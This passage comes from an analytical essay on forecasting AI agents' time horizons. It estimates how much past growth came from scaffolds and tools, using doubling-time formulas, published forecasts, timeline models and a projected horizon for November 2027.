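3. Estimate the tools' share of the growth in the logarithm of the horizon, ideally from a crossed design.
4. Decide whether tools will go on improving, and how fast.
5. Project the model's part and the tools' part separately, then add the doublings.

If horizons double every T months, they go through 12/T doublings a year. If a share f of that growth came from tools, models supplied the other (1 − f) × 12/T doublings. When the tool gains stop, only the model's part remains, and

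new doubling time = T / (1 − f)

The table applies this to the latest reported doubling time of 3.6 months.

| Tools' share of past growth | Doubling time once tools stop improving | Growth in a year |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3.6 months | 10-fold |
| 0.2 | 4.5 months | 6.3-fold |
| 0.42 | 6.2 months | 3.8-fold |

Both nonzero shares are illustrative. The 0.2 is a round number, and the 0.42 comes from the earlier example of two Claude models in a plain and an elaborate scaffold. That example covers one benchmark, SWE-bench Verified, and does not measure how much scaffolds improved over time.

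The 0.42 also averages two calculations, one that changes the model first and one that changes the tools first, and a forecaster may have a reason to prefer one of them. If tools stop improving today, every future model will run with today's tools. The closest past evidence is the gain from the older Claude model to the newer one when both used the elaborate scaffold, which was only 6.6 of the 16.2 points. That puts the tools' share at 59% and the new doubling time at almost nine months. In the invented package example, newer packages helped the newer model more than the older one, so changing the tools first lowers their share from 18% to 10%.

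### Correcting twice

The easiest mistake is to subtract tool gains that the data never contained. If evaluators ran every model in the same plain scaffold with the same libraries, f, the share of measured growth due to tools, may be near zero. Cutting the growth rate by 20% anyway would lengthen a 3.6-month doubling time to 4.5 months and lower the two-year forecast from about 100-fold growth to about 40-fold.

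Most models in METR's original series shared one scaffold, so little needs to be subtracted from the later part of that trend. METR now chooses a scaffold for each model, but its tests found no clear advantage for Claude Code or Codex, so subtracting even 0.2 may be too much for this series. A forecaster who uses human times updated for current tools should also avoid subtracting the gains that people and agents share, because the update already removes them.

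A plain-scaffold series can understate what the best available systems do. Cotra points to agents that wrote a browser and a C compiler, and argues that agents already seemed to have horizons of more than a hundred hours on extremely well-specified software tasks in March 2026, when the measured figure was about 12 hours. Redwood Research's *AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE tasks* also describes agents completing very large software engineering tasks with only moderately sophisticated scaffolding. These tasks differ from METR's, so the difference in horizons does not measure the effect of scaffolds. If a better scaffold did double every model's horizon, the best systems would reach each milestone one doubling time earlier than in the plain-scaffold series, but the doubling time would not change.

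Recent forecasts have mostly been too slow even without a correction for tools. In January 2026, when the best measured horizon was about five hours, Cotra's median forecast for the end of the year was 24 hours, with a 20% chance of more than about 40. By November, the best agents' horizon on METR's new suite was about a working week. Removing a fifth of the predicted doublings to correct for tools would have lowered the median forecast to about 18 hours. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, found that superforecasters, AI researchers and the general public had also underestimated progress over the preceding 18 months. Tools may still have contributed, since model progress may have sped up enough to hide a slowdown in tools, but this record is a reason to ask for evidence of tools' share of the growth before subtracting it.

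### One-off gains and compounding gains

Some improvements can happen only once. An evaluator can raise the horizon by connecting the test machine to the internet or installing a missing PDF library, but doing it again next year adds nothing.

Skill files may turn out to be a gain of this kind. On the simple success curve used earlier, the average gain from human-supplied files on SkillsBench corresponds to almost exactly one doubling of the horizon. If an evaluator had introduced such files during a year in which horizons doubled 3.3 times, the files would account for 30% of that year's growth. If the files then stayed the same and models kept improving at the same rate, the doubling time would lengthen from 3.6 to 5.1 months, though the horizon would keep the doubling gained from the files.

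Other gains make further gains easier. A better debugger helps engineers build the next scaffold, and records of successful runs in that scaffold help developers train the next model. In March 2025, Todd predicted that agent scaffolding would remain one of four drivers of progress through 2028, alongside pretraining, reinforcement learning and more computing power at the time of use. In October 2026, Todd wrote that all four were still working.

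Scaffolds that coordinate teams of agents could produce an unusually large gain. Cotra observes that a month-long project can usually be split into smaller jobs, while an hour of debugging is nearly impossible to divide among several people. If agents can reliably do 80-hour jobs, a scaffold in which some agents assign work to others might let them keep working on projects of any length. The agents' time horizon would then jump without any change in the model's weights. Cotra thinks this probably won't fully work, because dividing a six-month project cleanly enough might itself take two months, but expects it to work for a surprisingly large class of software projects.

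When models write the tools, the tools' part of the growth depends on the models. A forecaster then can't assume that tools will stall while models improve. Let k be the future pace of tool improvement compared with the past, so that k is 0 if tools stop improving, 1 if they continue as before and 2 if they improve twice as fast. The general formula is

new doubling time = T / (1 − f + kf)

With f = 0.2 and k = 2, a doubling time of 3.6 months shortens to 3.0 months, and yearly growth rises from 10-fold to 16-fold.

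Some evidence suggests that k could exceed 1. According to EconoTimes' *METR Finds Anthropic Benchmark Progress Accelerated 1.9-Fold Since October 2025* (2026), METR found faster improvement on Anthropic's own benchmark index and judged that AI probably drove much of it. *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, by Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), reports that METR put Anthropic's overall progress at about twice its historical rate, with anything from 1.3 to 3 times unsurprising, and guessed that AI caused perhaps 80% of the acceleration. The update converts these estimates into a 1.7-fold speed-up from AI.

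These figures cover all of Anthropic's AI development, including training, so they are only a rough guide to how fast tools will improve. Outsiders also cannot check much of the reasoning. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative. The 3.6-month doubling time comes from models that developers built with AI help, so applying the full 1.7 to it would count some of the acceleration twice.

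### A forecast at two levels of elicitation

In *Forecasting Frontier Language Model Agent Capabilities*, Pimpale, Højmark and colleagues (2025) made separate forecasts for plain and elaborate set-ups. They fitted a straight line relating models' release dates to their ratings on Chatbot Arena, a site where people compare two models' replies and pick the better one. They then fitted an S-shaped curve relating those ratings to benchmark scores. In tests on past data from six other benchmarks, this method had a typical error of about 9.5 percentage points for frontier models.

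The low-elicitation forecast used results from 17 models run in a simple scaffold with a command line, a Python shell and a file editor. Each run stopped after 50 messages or 2 million tokens. The high-elicitation forecast added the best results from public leaderboards. The same model's scores could differ greatly between the two sets of results. Claude 3.5 Sonnet scored about 33% on SWE-bench Verified in the simple scaffold and 62.2% in the best public one.

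The table compares their SWE-bench Verified forecasts with scores that models later reached.

| Set-up | Forecast for January 2026 | Score reached |
|---|---|---|
| Plain scaffold | 54% | 64.9% (Claude 4 Sonnet, released in May 2025, in mini-SWE-agent) |
| Best available | 87% | 80.9% (best reported score in early 2026) |

The high forecast was 6 points too optimistic, which is within the method's typical error. The low forecast was far too pessimistic. Claude 3.7 Sonnet, released the month the paper appeared, scored 52.8% in mini-SWE-agent, and its successor passed the January 2026 forecast eight months early. Pimpale and colleagues also expected plain scaffolds to reach 90% only in January 2028, but Claude Opus 5 scored 97.0% in mini-SWE-agent in 2026. Mini-SWE-agent has fewer tools than their scaffold, though their 50-message limit may have lowered their scores.

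The forecasts implied that the gap between the two set-ups, measured in log-odds, would widen from 1.2 for Claude 3.5 Sonnet to 1.7 by January 2026. According to the scores in the table, it instead narrowed to 0.8, or further if a later model scored higher than Claude 4 Sonnet in a plain scaffold. Later models could apparently do in a plain scaffold much of what had once required an elaborate one.

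That result is a reason not to extend the trends for the plain and elaborate set-ups as if they were independent. But memorized fixes and flawed tasks may have distorted the scores in both set-ups.

On Cybench, a set of cybersecurity exercises, the forecasts for January 2026 were much closer together, at 55% and 66%. Pimpale and colleagues suspected that people had put less effort into building scaffolds for it. An elicitation gap therefore partly measures how hard people have tried so far, and a small gap on a neglected benchmark may grow. For RE-Bench, Pimpale and colleagues had only METR's data, from tests with little elicitation, and made a single forecast of 0.73, where 1 is the expert baseline.

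### Tool gains expressed as training compute

*AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining* (Davidson, Denain and colleagues, 2023) made an earlier attempt, in the GPT-4 era, to estimate the gains from tools. It surveyed "post-training enhancements", which include tools, prompts, scaffolds, methods for choosing between answers and extra training on selected data. To compare gains across benchmarks, it converted each one into an equivalent increase in training compute, the amount of calculation used to train a model.

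Suppose a model trained with compute C reaches a certain score with an enhancement. If a model without the enhancement would need compute C′ to reach the same score, then

compute-equivalent gain = C′ / C

For example, on a set of programming problems, GPT-3.5 in LATS, a scaffold that searches through several possible solutions, beat GPT-4 with a few worked examples in its prompt. Davidson and colleagues estimated that GPT-4 took about ten times as much compute to train, so the gain from LATS was equivalent to more than a tenfold increase in training compute. LATS also used about 80 times as much compute per problem. On questions of fact, arithmetic and dates, Toolformer, a small model trained to call a calculator, a search engine and other tools, beat a GPT-3 model trained with 20 times as much compute. Most of the enhancements in the survey had gains equivalent to more than a fivefold increase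 in training compute.

A forecaster cannot use these numbers as f in the formula. A gain of 10 is measured by comparing a model with and without a scaffold at one point in time, while f depends on how much better this year's scaffolds are than last year's. Many of the gains also applied to narrow kinds of task, whereas more training compute usually helps with many kinds.

Gains from different techniques do not simply multiply. Davidson and colleagues cite AlphaCode, a 2022 programming system whose developers added six enhancements one after another. The share of problems solved rose from 6.7% to 12.2%, but two enhancements produced almost all of the gain and three slightly lowered the score. Converting a higher score into an equivalent increase in training compute can also fail. For one model with extra mathematics training and a vote among its answers, extrapolation from a mathematics benchmark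 gave a gain equivalent to 1.2 million times more training compute. Davidson and colleagues considered some of their estimates implausibly high and attributed this to the relationship they had assumed between compute and scores.

Researchers still lack a reliable growth rate for post-training enhancements such as tools. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* lists the rate of progress in post-training among the big open problems. *Recent and forecasted rates of software and hardware* collects estimates of how much AI progress comes from software of all kinds rather than more computing power. Epoch AI put the share at 35% on its website, while Anson Ho, an Epoch researcher, informally estimated about 50%, partly to allow for post-training enhancements. The 15-point difference is a judgment about a broad category that includes more than tools.

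### How timeline models treat tools

AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (2025) predicts when AI will fully automate coding at a leading AI company. It measures capability mainly by effective compute, which is training compute multiplied by the efficiency of the software that uses it. The model estimates the effective compute needed for full automation by extrapolating METR's time horizons. It adjusts for AI's contribution to research and for changes in computing power and human labor, but its overview lists no separate input for scaffolds or tools. If better scaffolds lengthened the horizons, the model would count the gain as an increase in effective compute and include it in the projection.

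The forecast date depends heavily on the assumed trend. One set of estimates by Daniel Kokotajlo, a co-author of the model, put full coding automation in 2034 with steady exponential growth in horizons, and in 2030 with the faster doubling time of about four months seen in recent models. In AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), Kokotajlo's median moved from late 2029 to mid-2028, partly because the team had switched to METR's revised suite and added newer models. The revision had shortened the measured doubling time, so some of the change in the forecast may come from METR's new tasks and testing software.

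Kokotajlo attributed much of the faster growth since 2024 to companies scaling up reinforcement learning, and expected growth to slow once such training used most of their training compute. Reinforcement learning also teaches models to use tools. A forecaster who subtracts one share of the growth for reinforcement learning and another for tools may therefore subtract the same gains twice.

In *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (August 2026), Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead added AI companies' revenue and coding uplift as alternatives to time horizons. Coding uplift is how many times faster the companies' software engineers work with AI. They prefer uplift because it is unclear what time horizon would correspond to full automation, or whether any finite horizon would. Kokotajlo estimated that uplift was 2 and would have to reach 20, and that uplift minus 1 was doubling every five months. Growing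 from 1 to 19 at that rate takes 4.2 doublings, or about 21 months.

Uplift includes the effect of whatever scaffolds and libraries the engineers use, so it is better than a plain-scaffold horizon for forecasting deployed work, but it does not separate the sources of growth. If tools accounted for a fifth of the growth in uplift and then stopped improving, the 21 months would become about 27. All three methods gave similar dates, which Lifland and colleagues found somewhat encouraging. But company revenue and engineers' speed also depend on tools, so the agreement is not evidence that tools contribute little.

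Thomas Kwa's *A simpler AI timelines model predicts 99% AI R&D automation in ~2032* (METR, 2026) does not use time horizons, because the AI Futures Model is so sensitive to assumptions about them. It assumes that software efficiency currently grows 5-fold a year and training compute 2.6-fold, so effective compute grows 13-fold. The share of AI research tasks that AI can automate then follows an S-shaped curve. This model also has no separate term for tools.

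On these figures, a compute-equivalent gain of 10, like the minimum estimate for LATS, would equal about 11 months of growth in effective compute. A slowdown in tools would have a smaller effect here than in the formula for horizons, because compute would keep growing. If tools supplied a fifth of the growth in software efficiency and then stopped improving, software efficiency would grow 3.6-fold a year instead of 5-fold. Effective compute would still grow 9.4-fold a year, and on a logarithmic scale its growth would slow by only 13%. To estimate how quickly better models lead to more automation, Kwa suggests having older models attempt the jobs people now give to newer ones. If researchers gave the older models current tools, the test would also help measure how much tools contribute.

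*Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* (2025) makes a stronger assumption. In its main model, algorithmic progress depends only on previous progress and the compute available for experiments, though an appendix considers adding human researchers. Writing a better scaffold takes mostly labor and fairly little experimental compute, so tools might keep improving during a compute shortage, when the main model would predict that all software progress slows.

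### A projection to November 2027

Suppose the best agents' horizon in November 2026 was 40 hours, or one working week, and had been doubling every 3.6 months. The table projects the horizon one year ahead. In every row, the growth due to the model continues at its past rate, and only the assumption about tools changes.

| Assumption about tools | Tools' past share 0.2 | Tools' past share 0.42 |
|---|---|---|
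| They stop improving | 250 hours (6 working weeks) | 150 hours (4 weeks) |
| They improve at the same pace | 400 hours (10 weeks) | 400 hours (10 weeks) |
| They improve twice as fast, because AI writes more of them | 640 hours (16 weeks) | 1,060 hours (27 weeks) |

For METR's tasks, 6 to 16 weeks is the more reasonable range, because METR's tests of different scaffolds found little difference between them. If tools accounted for none of the past growth, the corrected forecast is 10 weeks in every row. As long as models keep improving, the bottom row is more plausible than the top one, because better models can write better tools. The evidence on how much better those tools are is mixed.

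The range leaves out other uncertainties that could easily be larger, such as errors in the human task times used to estimate the 40 hours. Faster or slower progress in the models themselves would also change every row.

The assumption about tools makes little difference for near milestones. With a past share of 0.2, agents reach a horizon of one working month (about 167 hours) between late May and late August 2027. They reach a working year of 2,000 hours between April and December 2028.
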